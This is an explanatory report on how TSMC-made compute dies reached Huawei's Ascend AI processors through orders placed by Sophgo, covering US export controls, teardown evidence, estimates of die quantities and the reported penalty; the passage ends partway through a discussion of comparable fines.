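# TSMC-Made Chips in Huawei's Ascend Processors: The Sophgo Case and Its Consequences

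## The companies, the chip and the export rules before October 2024

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had made the processor inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's best AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding, citing people familiar with an unpublished report. US export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, and most observers had believed China could make the 910B itself. The processor was traced to Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not on any US blacklist at the time.

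### From design to product

Most companies that sell advanced chips don't own a factory. They design the chips and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. The foundry gives the designer a software kit that helps keep the design within the limits of its manufacturing process, and the designer sends back a finished layout. The foundry prints many copies of that layout on a silicon wafer, and each copy, once cut out, is called a die.

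A packaging and test company turns a die into a processor by mounting it on a base, usually alongside other dies and memory, and testing the assembled package. The packaged chip then goes to whoever builds the boards and servers. In Huawei's first Ascend 910, the package holds a compute die, a separate input/output die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the compute die at 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, or about 456 square millimetres, so 120 fit on a standard wafer.

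Each of these companies has different information about the chip. The foundry has the complete layout, from which it can work out the die's size, its transistor count and the repeated blocks that distinguish an AI processor. It also knows the name on the order and the delivery address. It has no direct view of the final buyer, and unless it also does the packaging, it may never see the finished processor. The packaging company knows which dies and memory go together but may not know who designed the circuits.

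In its annual report, released in April 2025, TSMC stressed that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into the use and users of final products (Taipei Times, 2025). By then, TSMC had an obvious interest in making this point. The statement is fair about a foundry's knowledge of its customers' customers, but much weaker about its knowledge of the chip, because a foundry needs a die's layout to manufacture it.

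A customer who wants only the compute die can send TSMC just the layout for that die, which need not contain any reference to Huawei. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cited unnamed industry sources who described orders of this kind, with a third party buying on Huawei's behalf. Tom's Hardware thought Huawei could not possibly get such a complex design past TSMC under another company's name, but that objection assumes the customer orders the whole package.

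### Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei released the Ascend 910 in 2019, and TSMC made the chip on a 7-nanometre process. According to CSET's reading of the technical documents, the fastest version could perform about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second. On paper, that was close to Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020. Data centres affiliated with the Chinese government installed the Ascend 910. US export rules issued in 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC, and production stopped.

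A second generation, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. It is different from the "910 B", with a space, which was a first-generation model. CSET, like most analysts before the teardown, believed the 910B was made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese foundry with scarce 7-nanometre capacity. The 910B had 20 to 25 active cores, down from 30 to 32 in the first generation, but each core had an extra vector unit and ran at a higher clock speed. The top model reached about 400 trillion operations per second.

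CSET suggested that the cores were missing either because SMIC's process left so many defects that Huawei had to switch some cores off, or because Huawei had designed a smaller die to get more chips from each wafer. In both cases, CSET assumed that SMIC was the manufacturer. If TSMC made some of the dies, the core count is weaker evidence about the state of Chinese manufacturing than it seemed.

Differences in layout suggest that the TSMC die was not old stock, meaning a first-generation 910 made before the cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the two compute dies and found many similarities but also large differences, including a lower number of cores in one of them. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to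 Huawei* (2024).

Huawei later put two compute dies of the 910B type into one package and sold it as the 910C, which TechInsights (2025) has also analysed. According to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, the newer Ascend 950 had entered commercial use by September 2026.

### Sophgo and Bitmain

Sophgo's founder, Micree Zhan, had earlier co-founded Bitmain, a Beijing company that by 2018 was the world's largest designer of chips for bitcoin mining. Zhan wanted Bitmain to expand into AI chips, but his co-founder, Jihan Wu, did not. Their fight for control lasted until January 2021, when Wu left. Asia Times dates Sophgo's founding to April 2019, while eeNews Europe's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* describes it as a 2020 spin-off from Bitmain.

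The two companies remained connected. Jon Peddie Research's *Bitmain's AI chips are real and radioactive* puts Zhan's stake in Sophgo at about 22% and notes that the firms share domain registries and email contacts. In 2023 Sophgo wrote to the US Federal Communications Commission from a Bitmain address.

Sophgo's documented products are real but small. Its BM1688 chip performs 4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, one eightieth of the first Ascend 910's rate, and related chips ship in compact boxes that run AI models on site. A die of the Ascend's class would have been a very large step up, though not an absurd one on its face, because Sophgo's *Company Information* page lists computing centres and large AI models among the company's markets. Sophgo denies ever having done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. It was on no US restricted list when the story broke, as eeNews Europe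 pointed out, so a check of the customer's name alone would not have flagged it.

### The control on the customer

Two separate US controls applied to TSMC, and only one depended on Huawei's involvement. The one that did began with the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, uses this list to name organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. An interdepartmental committee can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. The US added Huawei in May 2019. A year later the listing covered Huawei and more than 100 affiliates, according to Alston & Bird's *Commerce Imposes New Export Control Restrictions* (2020).

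The listing stopped American suppliers but did much less to stop TSMC from making chips in Taiwan that Huawei had designed in China, because US rules apply only to goods under US jurisdiction. BIS closed most of that gap on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, which puts certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment under US export controls. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) explained that a finished chip fell under the rule if a single essential item in its production process derived from the specified US technology. To keep supplying Huawei, a foundry therefore had to stop using American tools and software.

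This choice was expensive for TSMC, since Huawei was its second-largest customer after Apple, according to Silicon Republic (2020). Frumusanu (2020) reported that TSMC nevertheless stopped processing new Huawei orders on the day the rule was issued. Chips already in production had a grace period, which the law firm Orrick (2020) described as ending on 14 September. TSMC (2021) stated in its annual report that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since 15 September 2020.

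BIS had meanwhile widened the rule again in August and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list (Best, Dayanim and colleagues, 2020, *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*). These changes did not remove the basic weakness of a control on customers, which is that it depends on the foundry knowing who the customer is. An order placed in another company's name hides the customer's identity.

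### The control on the chip

From October 2022, a second barrier depended on the chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created a control category, 3A090, for powerful AI chips and required a licence to send them to China. A new direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made abroad with US technology. Shipping bare silicon did not avoid the licence requirement, because the same performance limits applied to wafers, finished or unfinished, once their function was determined.

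The 2022 version of the rules, which applied to chips from 21 October that year, covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's processing performance, calculated by multiplying its operations per second by their bit length, had to score at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips, excluding ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A designer could therefore avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its computing power.

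BIS dropped the connection test a year later. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective from 17 November 2023, defines total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting each step as two operations. Published figures normally include this factor, so multiplying them by the bit length gives the result. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

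A chip falls into 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful chips, if it meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more, where density is TPP divided by the area of the advanced logic dies in square millimetres

The density test is there to stop a buyer from simply acquiring a larger number of smaller chips that together match a restricted one.

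A commonly cited figure for the 910B is 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which EvoKernel's specification page for the chip, *昇腾 910B*, lists as the vendor's claim. Multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of 5,120, about 7% above the limit. But the figure is doubtful, because EvoKernel also gives the chip 32 cores, and CSET reports both numbers for the first-generation 910. CSET's figures for the 910B itself vary by model, so it is safer to calculate the TPP of each model separately.

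| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | 4,800 or more? | Source of the performance figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, fastest model | 320 | 5,120 | Yes | CSET |
| Ascend 910B4 | 280 | 4,480 | No | CSET |
| Ascend 910B3 | 313 | 5,008 | Yes | CSET |
| Ascend 910B, fastest model | 400 | 6,400 | Yes | CSET |
| Sophgo BM1688 | 4 | 128 (from its 8-bit rate) | No | Jon Peddie Research |

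CSET calculates performance by multiplying 8,704 operations per cycle per core by the number of cores and the clock speed. For 20 cores at 1.8 gigahertz, the result is 313 trillion operations per second.

With a TPP of 4,480, the 910B4 falls below the main limit of 4,800, but its performance density would almost certainly bring it under the controls. Its compute die would have to measure more than about 757 square millimetres, two thirds larger than the die of the first 910, to keep the density below 5.92. The category also excludes chips under 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so a customer could in principle have described a weaker version that way. Above 4,800, the same description only made the chip eligible for a notification procedure, which for a shipment to China meant telling BIS in advance.

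From 17 November 2023, supplying a data-centre die of the 910B's class to any customer in China, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, required a US licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement applied whether or not Huawei was involved. TSMC would have needed a licence even if Sophgo had designed the die itself and meant to sell it to a Chinese university.

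Whether shipments earlier in 2023 needed a licence is less certain. The 2022 limits still applied, and they depended on connection speed as well as processing performance, so the processing figure alone cannot establish that a licence was required. EvoKernel lists a chip-to-chip link of 392 gigabytes per second for the 910B, well under the limit of 600. This does not settle the question, because the limit covered the total over all inputs and outputs, and a bare compute die may not have the same total as the finished package. The 2023 limits applied to all shipments in 2024.

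The foundry still had to recognise when a chip fell under the rules. It could not read a chip's TPP directly from the layout, because part of the calculation, such as the clock speed, depends on what the designer declares. In 2023 BIS introduced a warning sign to help foundries. If a Chinese customer ordered a chip for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry was to presume that a licence was probably necessary until it had established otherwise. The warning applied only if the foundry knew that both features were present. It could count the transistors itself, but the memory is added during packaging, possibly at another company's plant. BIS addressed the problem again in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

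## How the die was found, traced to Sophgo and counted

TechInsights brought the supply to light by taking apart a Huawei product; neither of the US controls had revealed it. According to heise online's *Surprise*, the firm bought an Atlas 300T A2, a plug-in card for training AI models, and ground down its processor.

### What a teardown can establish

To tear down a chip, analysts separate the package into its parts, then polish down each die to photograph and measure its layers. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, a report on the first-generation chip, covers the manufacturing process, the layers of metal wiring, the memory cells and the cost of production. Details like these can identify the foundry because it sets the dimensions of the transistors and basic memory cells, even though the customer decides what the circuit does. Two foundries that both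 advertise a "7-nanometre" process build it differently.

TechInsights concluded that the 910B's main die was made with N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process meant for high clock speeds, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TechInsights already knew SMIC's 7-nanometre work, having earlier attributed a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, to SMIC. The 910B's packaging resembled TSMC's method of mounting a processor die and memory side by side on a slab of silicon, but the analysts suspected a Chinese copy. If they were right, TSMC made the die and another company, probably in China, assembled the processor.

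A teardown cannot show who ordered a die or when it changed hands. When the news broke, heise online listed three possible explanations: Huawei was using up dies bought before the 2020 cut-off, TSMC was still producing for Huawei (directly or through a third party), or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process more closely than expected. Old stock was a serious possibility because Huawei had hoarded TSMC chips in 2020 and released a laptop that ran on one of them in late 2023.

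The die's size suggests that it wasn't leftover stock of the first Ascend 910. TSMC made that chip's 456-square-millimetre die on N7+, a different version of its 7-nanometre process, according to TechInsights. The 910B's die was a new design and about 46 percent larger, at 665.61 square millimetres, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS. Size alone doesn't rule out a batch of 910B dies made before September 2020, and Bloomberg noted that it was unclear whether Huawei had designed or ordered the chip before its blacklisting. The later discovery of a matching order from another customer made old stock unlikely.

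CSET had suggested that Huawei might have cut the number of cores to get a smaller die, but the measurement showed that the die was larger. The 910B4 version fell below the main US performance limit, but with a die of 665.61 square millimetres, its performance density is about 6.7. That is above the density limit of 5.92, so the 2023 rules covered it too.

### The events of October 2024

TechInsights told TSMC what it had found before publishing anything, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, according to a source in Reuters' *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (Freifeld, 2024). The source said TSMC did so "a couple of weeks" before the 22 October report. A Taiwanese official told Reuters that the episode began on 11 October at the earliest, according to The Hindu's *TSMC halts chip supply to customer after finding it in Huawei product* (2024).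 Fortune reported that an official in Taipei also told AFP that TSMC discovered on 11 October that a customer's chips had ended up with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to that customer around mid-October, according to the source for Bloomberg's *TSMC Cuts Off Client After Discovering Chips Sent to Huawei* (2024).

These accounts agree to within about a week, except for one date. Asia Times says TechInsights reported the find on 9 October, but Reuters wrote on 22 October that the report had not yet come out. TechInsights sells its analyses to subscribers, so an earlier release to them alone might explain the difference, but nobody has confirmed one.

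On 18 October, before the teardown was public, the news site The Information reported that US officials were looking into whether TSMC had made AI or smartphone chips for Huawei. TSMC promised to act promptly to ensure compliance (Lim, 2024, *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’*). Bloomberg and Reuters reported the teardown on 22 October. Reports the next day said that TSMC had cut off a customer and had told both Washington and Taipei. It had not given Taipei the customer's name.

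TSMC stressed in its statements that it had contacted the Commerce Department "proactively". It did go to the department before the press had the story but, according to Reuters, only after an outside laboratory had told it where its die had been found. BIS officials also met TSMC executives in mid-October to discuss whether third-party distributors might be giving China access to restricted technology. A source told Bloomberg that the meeting did not touch on the TechInsights report.

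### The match with Sophgo's order

On Saturday 26 October, The Information and then Reuters named the customer as Sophgo. Two people familiar with the matter told Freifeld and Potkin that Sophgo had ordered TSMC chips that matched the one on the 910B (*TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*). According to Asia Financial, the Financial Times had earlier reported, without naming the customer, that TSMC had told US officials about an order for a chip similar to the 910B.

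Neither report describes the comparison, but it most likely took place inside TSMC, which keeps the layouts its customers send. The anonymous sources described the match both as an identical layout and as a "similar" chip. An identical layout would be near-conclusive evidence that the dies came from Sophgo's order, while similarity would be weaker evidence.

Taiwan's economic ministry told AFP that the customer was "an old client" whose dealings with TSMC went back to before the 2020 cut-off. That description fits Sophgo reasonably well. Sophgo dates only from 2019 or 2020, but its chief executive had founded Sophon, one of the companies that later merged into it, in 2016, according to Asia Times.

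Sophgo replied on 27 October that it and its product had nothing to do with the US investigation, that it had complied with all export control laws, and that it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Bitmain issued its own denial a day later and threatened to sue media outlets that spread false information. heise online found Sophgo's involvement surprising because Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes for its mining chips and had a great deal to lose. That is a reasonable point, though a large enough order could outweigh the risk.

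Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since 2020 and told Bloomberg that it "has never launched the 910B chip". Both statements could be literally true even if Huawei had the chips. If Sophgo placed the orders, Huawei itself produced nothing through TSMC. Huawei had also never held a launch event for the 910B, although the Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server containing it in August 2023 and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year, according to Bloomberg.

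The public record does not show how the dies passed from Sophgo to Huawei, and Reuters could not determine it. Sophgo might have sold them directly to Huawei, or to a middleman without knowing the middleman's buyer, and a packaging company must have handled them at some point. CSIS, citing unnamed sources, says Huawei used "shell companies". The term does not fit Sophgo well, because Sophgo had real products and staff.

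Asia Times cites an article from the Chinese news site TMTPost, since removed from the internet in China, which said that a Bitmain unit worked with Huawei on a bitcoin wallet in 2018 and that Sophgo's first legal representative had previously worked at Huawei. These links make contact between the companies plausible but don't document a sale of dies. Asia Times also cites an August 2024 article by Richard Hu Weixing of the University of Macau, who wrote that some mainland firms had used TSMC's services through two Bitmain units in Taiwan. If Hu is right, there was a precedent for ordering from TSMC through companies linked to Bitmain.

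### Three estimates of the quantity

Neither TSMC nor the US government has published the number of dies. Three outside estimates appeared in the spring of 2025, based on quite different kinds of evidence.

In March CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. The figure comes from unnamed government officials. CSIS doesn't say whether they had seen TSMC's shipping records, and it qualifies the conclusion it draws with the words "if true".

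Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that nearly 3 million chips matched the design Sophgo had ordered and "likely" went to Huawei. The figure therefore includes a judgement about where the chips ended up. Reuters published the estimate on 8 April, and Claims Journal carried the story as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The story does not explain Heim's method.

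Eight days later the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a figure of 2.9 million. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. Their production figures come from SemiAnalysis's commercial model of the data-centre industry.

These should not be treated as three independent measurements. Heim commented on a draft of the CSIS report, and his estimate and SemiAnalysis's are close enough that they may share a source. Patel and colleagues may have worked backwards to their $500 million figure from a possible penalty, which they mention right after it. Reuters had just reported that the penalty could be $1 billion or more, under rules that allow up to twice the value of the transactions, which implies transactions of at least $500 million. "More than 2 million" is compatible with 2.9 million,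 and the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than 2 to 3 million dies.

A rough calculation can test whether $500 million is consistent with 2.9 million dies. CSIS estimates that about 80 dies of this size fit on a standard wafer. If a wafer cost $10,000, an illustrative figure because TSMC does not publish its prices, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. To get 2.9 million usable dies, TSMC would have needed about 73% of them to work well enough to sell.

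That share is plausible. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, roughly 41.5% of its processor dies had no defects, according to CSIS. Many flawed dies are still usable because the designer can switch off the damaged core, and Huawei sold versions of the 910B with different numbers of active cores. If every die worked, the same order would imply a price of about $13,800 per wafer. The check supports the order of magnitude but isn't precise enough to distinguish 2 million from 3 million.

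### From dies to processors

The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Packaging destroys some dies, because a fault in joining two dies and their memory can ruin the whole unit. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. The table shows how many 910Cs Huawei could have made under each estimate if it had used every die for them.

| Estimate | Dies | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs if 75% survive packaging |
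|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2 million (its minimum) | 1 million | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | about 1.09 million |
| Heim | 3 million (rounded up) | 1.5 million | about 1.13 million |

In practice Huawei split the dies between the two products. Patel and colleagues calculated that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That calculation uses every die and allows for no packaging losses, so the real output from these dies must be lower.

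For comparison, Nvidia reportedly shipped about 1 million H20 chips, which were made for the Chinese market, to China in 2024. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running finished models and was unattractive for training new ones.

Huawei also needed memory to use the processor dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before US controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. At eight stacks per processor, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, so the memory stock was roughly in proportion to the supply of dies.

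TechInsights examined Huawei's Ascend chips again in 2025, this time the 910C. It completed its first analyses by 25 August and later found TSMC-made dies in multiple samples, along with an older type of HBM and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo a year earlier, so Huawei had either stockpiled the dies or found a new way to get them from TSMC.

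TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced product. It added that production and sales of the chip had since stopped, as Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported. TSMC had good reason to prefer the explanation that the die came from a stockpile, but that explanation fits the estimates, because 2 million or more dies would easily have lasted into late 2025.

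Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that they believed Huawei was still getting network switch chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. The 910C teardown neither supports nor contradicts this, because it concerns different chips.

### How much Huawei depended on the stock

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, according to the same September 2025 analysis. These totals do not separate processors with TSMC dies from those with SMIC dies. Patel and colleagues wrote that the "die bank" from TSMC sustained Huawei's production through both years and that output would otherwise have been much lower. They also rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips.

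Their figures imply that the two years' output required roughly 2 million dies, at two for each 910C and one for each of the others, or about 2.6 million if a quarter failed in packaging. A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies would have covered even the higher figure, but with only 2 million Huawei would have needed several hundred thousand more from SMIC. In April SemiAnalysis had gone further, reporting that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. It did not say how many samples there were, and a few purchased cards are weak evidence about hundreds of thousands of processors.

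SMIC could not easily have made the 2.9 million dies itself. CSIS estimated that in early 2025 SMIC produced about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, with only 16 fully working Ascend dies on each. At that rate, the dies would have taken SMIC's entire 7-nanometre production for nine months, leaving nothing for Huawei's phones or other customers. The Financial Times had reported that 40% of dies worked, twice the share in CSIS's estimate, which would halve the time, but CSIS's industry sources disputed that figure.

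Nobody has published a count of the remaining stock, so there are only forecasts of when it would run out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to last at most nine more months, until about June 2026. In a 2026 analysis, the research group Epoch AI found that Huawei had used much of its combined stockpile of foreign dies and memory in 2025, and assumed it would use the rest during 2026.

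Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 still includes 430,000 910Cs, which would need at least 860,000 dies. Epoch derived the 910C figure from the memory available, so it doesn't show who made the dies. If Huawei started with 2.9 million TSMC dies, it would have entered 2026 with roughly 300,000 to 900,000 left, and SMIC would probably have had to supply some of the dies for those 910Cs.

Huawei's processor production has not fallen with the end of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, half of them a version of the new Ascend 950 that does not use scarce HBM. The 950 relies much more on SMIC. It has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, where the 910C had two of about 665, most likely because a smaller die has a better chance of leaving SMIC's factory without a defect.

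## The halt in supply, the US investigation and the reported penalty

Taiwan's economic ministry said TSMC had shipped nothing to Sophgo after 11 October 2024, according to an AFP story carried by Fortune. TSMC said that month that it was not aware of being under investigation. The US Commerce Department told Freifeld and Potkin that it knew of the reports but could not comment on whether it was investigating. Within a month, the department had also restricted TSMC's business with China's other AI chip designers. By April 2025, unnamed sources had told Reuters that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. No such fine had become public by early December 2026.

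### The November 2024 suspension

On Friday 8 November 2024, the Chinese trade site Ijiwei reported that from the following Monday, TSMC would stop supplying Chinese design companies with AI and graphics chips made at 7 nanometres or below. The halt looked like TSMC's own decision until that weekend, when Freifeld and Potkin (2024) reported in *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* that the Commerce Department had ordered it in a letter.

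*U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (The Hindu, 2024) cites a single person familiar with the matter, who said TSMC had notified its customers because of the letter. The order therefore came before the notice, although the public heard about the notice first. The department declined to comment, and TSMC said only that it complied with the law.

Officials call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. US export regulations allow BIS to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular goods, customers or destinations. Shipping without one is then a violation, just as it would be under a published rule. Sending a letter is much faster than drafting a rule for the whole industry. BIS used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia and AMD selling their best AI chips to China, and to restrict sales by the equipment makers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA.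 It later turned those restrictions into general rules.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. Unless Samsung received its own, it could still accept orders that TSMC had to refuse, provided the chips complied with existing rules. BIS closed that gap in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which also applied to other chipmakers.

According to Reuters' source, the letter covered chips for AI accelerators and graphics processors that were destined for China and made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. TSMC depended less on its customers' declarations under these criteria than under the performance limits in 3A090, but the criteria also blocked some chips that were slow enough to be legal under the published rules. By this description, the letter did not affect phone processors or bitcoin-mining chips.

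*TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Che, 2025) cites one source as saying that the halt affected companies including the Chinese AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. The loss was bearable for TSMC because AI chips were only part of its sales to mainland China, which analysts expected to reach $10.4 billion in 2024, or 12% of its revenue. The halt gave US officials time to check whether any of the affected companies were passing chips to Huawei.

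### PowerAIR and the Entity List

Che reported on 10 January 2025, citing three sources, that TSMC had cut ties with a second suspect customer, the Singapore company PowerAIR, after a customer review prompted by the Huawei discovery. Neither TSMC nor Huawei responded to questions about it. PowerAIR had no website or listed telephone number. Singapore's business registry gave its main activities as engineering design and consultancy, and its address as an office in a downtown skyscraper.

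The company was incorporated in September 2023, a month after iFlytek unveiled a server containing the 910B, so it can't have been the source of the first 910B dies. Its Singapore address may still have been useful, because under the 2023 chip rules an order from a Singaporean firm with no visible Chinese parent would have attracted less attention than one from Beijing.

Six days after Che's report, the US government put PowerAIR on the Entity List together with Sophgo. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 16 organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Most are Sophgo companies, including its Singapore subsidiary. The listing supports the report that PowerAIR was under suspicion, but it doesn't confirm what, if anything, TSMC had made for the company.

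BIS gave the same reasons for listing all 16. They had supported the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons programmes and high-tech surveillance, they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". The last reason is more cautious than most of the press coverage, because BIS did not state that Sophgo had supplied Huawei. A listing legally requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is involved in harmful activities or is likely to become so. BIS's announcement of the listings, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), also described Sophgo and the others as "acting at the behest of Beijing", without giving evidence.

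Sophgo's entry covers everything under US export jurisdiction, including goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, and BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. A foundry that uses American tools therefore now needs a licence, which it is unlikely to get, to make not only AI processors for Sophgo but even its small, low-powered chips. Freifeld (2025), in *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, noted that Washington had listed other members of what it saw as Huawei's "shadow network" a few weeks earlier.

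### What TSMC could be charged with

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out in GZERO Media's *US takes a close look at TSMC and Huawei* that whether TSMC followed the rules and whether Huawei obtained restricted chips illegally are separate questions. Huawei could have deceived a foundry that had followed the rules. The two US controls on TSMC's business treat deception differently.

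BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) explains that under the Huawei rule, a foreign-made product needs a licence when there is "knowledge" that a listed Huawei company is a party to the transaction. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company that suspected as much can't avoid liability by choosing not to confirm it. But if Sophgo or someone behind it had concealed Huawei's involvement, TSMC would have a real defence.

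That defence wouldn't help much under the chip rule, which covered any Chinese customer, because TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. Lennart Heim, the RAND researcher who estimated the number of dies, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a chip with this AI design for a company headquartered in China, according to Claims Journal. This looks like the stronger case against TSMC, although it is clearest for deliveries after 17 November 2023, when the revised limits took effect.

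BIS does not have to prove in a civil case that a company meant to break the law, though criminal prosecution requires a wilful violation. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, blamed its shipments to a listed Chinese company on a "misunderstanding" of the regulations (Applied Materials, 2026) but still paid the maximum fine.

The German engineering group Bosch also misunderstood the law. In August 2020, a compliance employee wrongly told its sensor subsidiary by email that the new Huawei rule did not affect its products. The subsidiary relied on that advice for years, even after suppliers warned that the rule did apply. But Bosch knew it was selling to Huawei, whereas TSMC says it did not know where its chips would end up. A mistake about the customer could defeat a charge under the Huawei rule, unlike Bosch's mistake about the law.

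Several facts would count in TSMC's favour. Sophgo was a real chip company and a long-standing customer, and it was not on any restricted list when it placed the orders. Hanna Dohmen of CSET told GZERO Media that it would be surprising if TSMC had knowingly supplied Huawei, given what it stood to lose, including $6.6 billion in US government funding for its Arizona factories. TSMC also stopped the shipments and reported the matter itself.

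It is uncertain how much credit TSMC will receive for its report. BIS generally treats a disclosure as voluntary only if it arrives before the government has learned of the matter from another source and begun an inquiry. TSMC went to the Commerce Department in the first half of October, and on 17 October The Information reported that US officials were already looking into the company's work for Huawei. It is not publicly known whether TSMC went to the department before officials began looking into the matter, or whether it filed a formal disclosure.

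TSMC's checks on Sophgo before accepting the order could matter even more, but TSMC has not described them. The Bosch case shows what a supplier can ask for. In September 2020 a packaging and test company wrote to Bosch's subsidiary to explain the new rule, asked it to certify whether its products would go to Huawei, and followed up when the answer was inadequate. A similar certificate from Sophgo would help TSMC defend against a charge under the Huawei rule, but it would be of little use if the die itself required a licence.

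The chip's design is the most awkward evidence for TSMC to explain. Investigators could ask whether its engineers should have noticed the similarity to the first Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei, and why Sophgo, known for small, low-powered chips, suddenly needed millions of very large ones. These are grounds for suspicion, but TSMC may have had good answers.

BIS had more direct evidence against Cadence, an American supplier of chip design software, than any that has emerged about TSMC's dealings with Sophgo. Cadence admitted selling to a Chinese military university through an alias, and BIS (2025) found that the company knew or had reason to know who the real user was. Some of the equipment was on the university's campus, and the university and the supposedly separate customer shared staff. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) treats the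 case as an example of liability for "reason to know".

### The $1 billion figure and comparable cases

On 8 April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, citing people who were not authorised to speak publicly. They derived the figure from the legal maximum. For each violation, BIS can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is higher. With orders of about $500 million, an estimate by SemiAnalysis that may itself derive from the reported fine, the calculation is:

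2 × $500 million = $1 billion

The maximum fine depends on how many dies TSMC shipped in violation of the rules. SemiAnalysis's figures imply a price of about $172 per die. At that price, CSIS's minimum of 2 million dies would be worth about $345 million, and the maximum fine would fall to about $690 million. If BIS charged TSMC only for shipments after November 2023, the maximum would be even lower.

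The Reuters sources described the maximum penalty the law allows. In most settlements BIS imposes less than that, and often much less, because of mitigating factors, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The last column of the table multiplies $500 million in orders by each company's ratio of penalty to transaction value.

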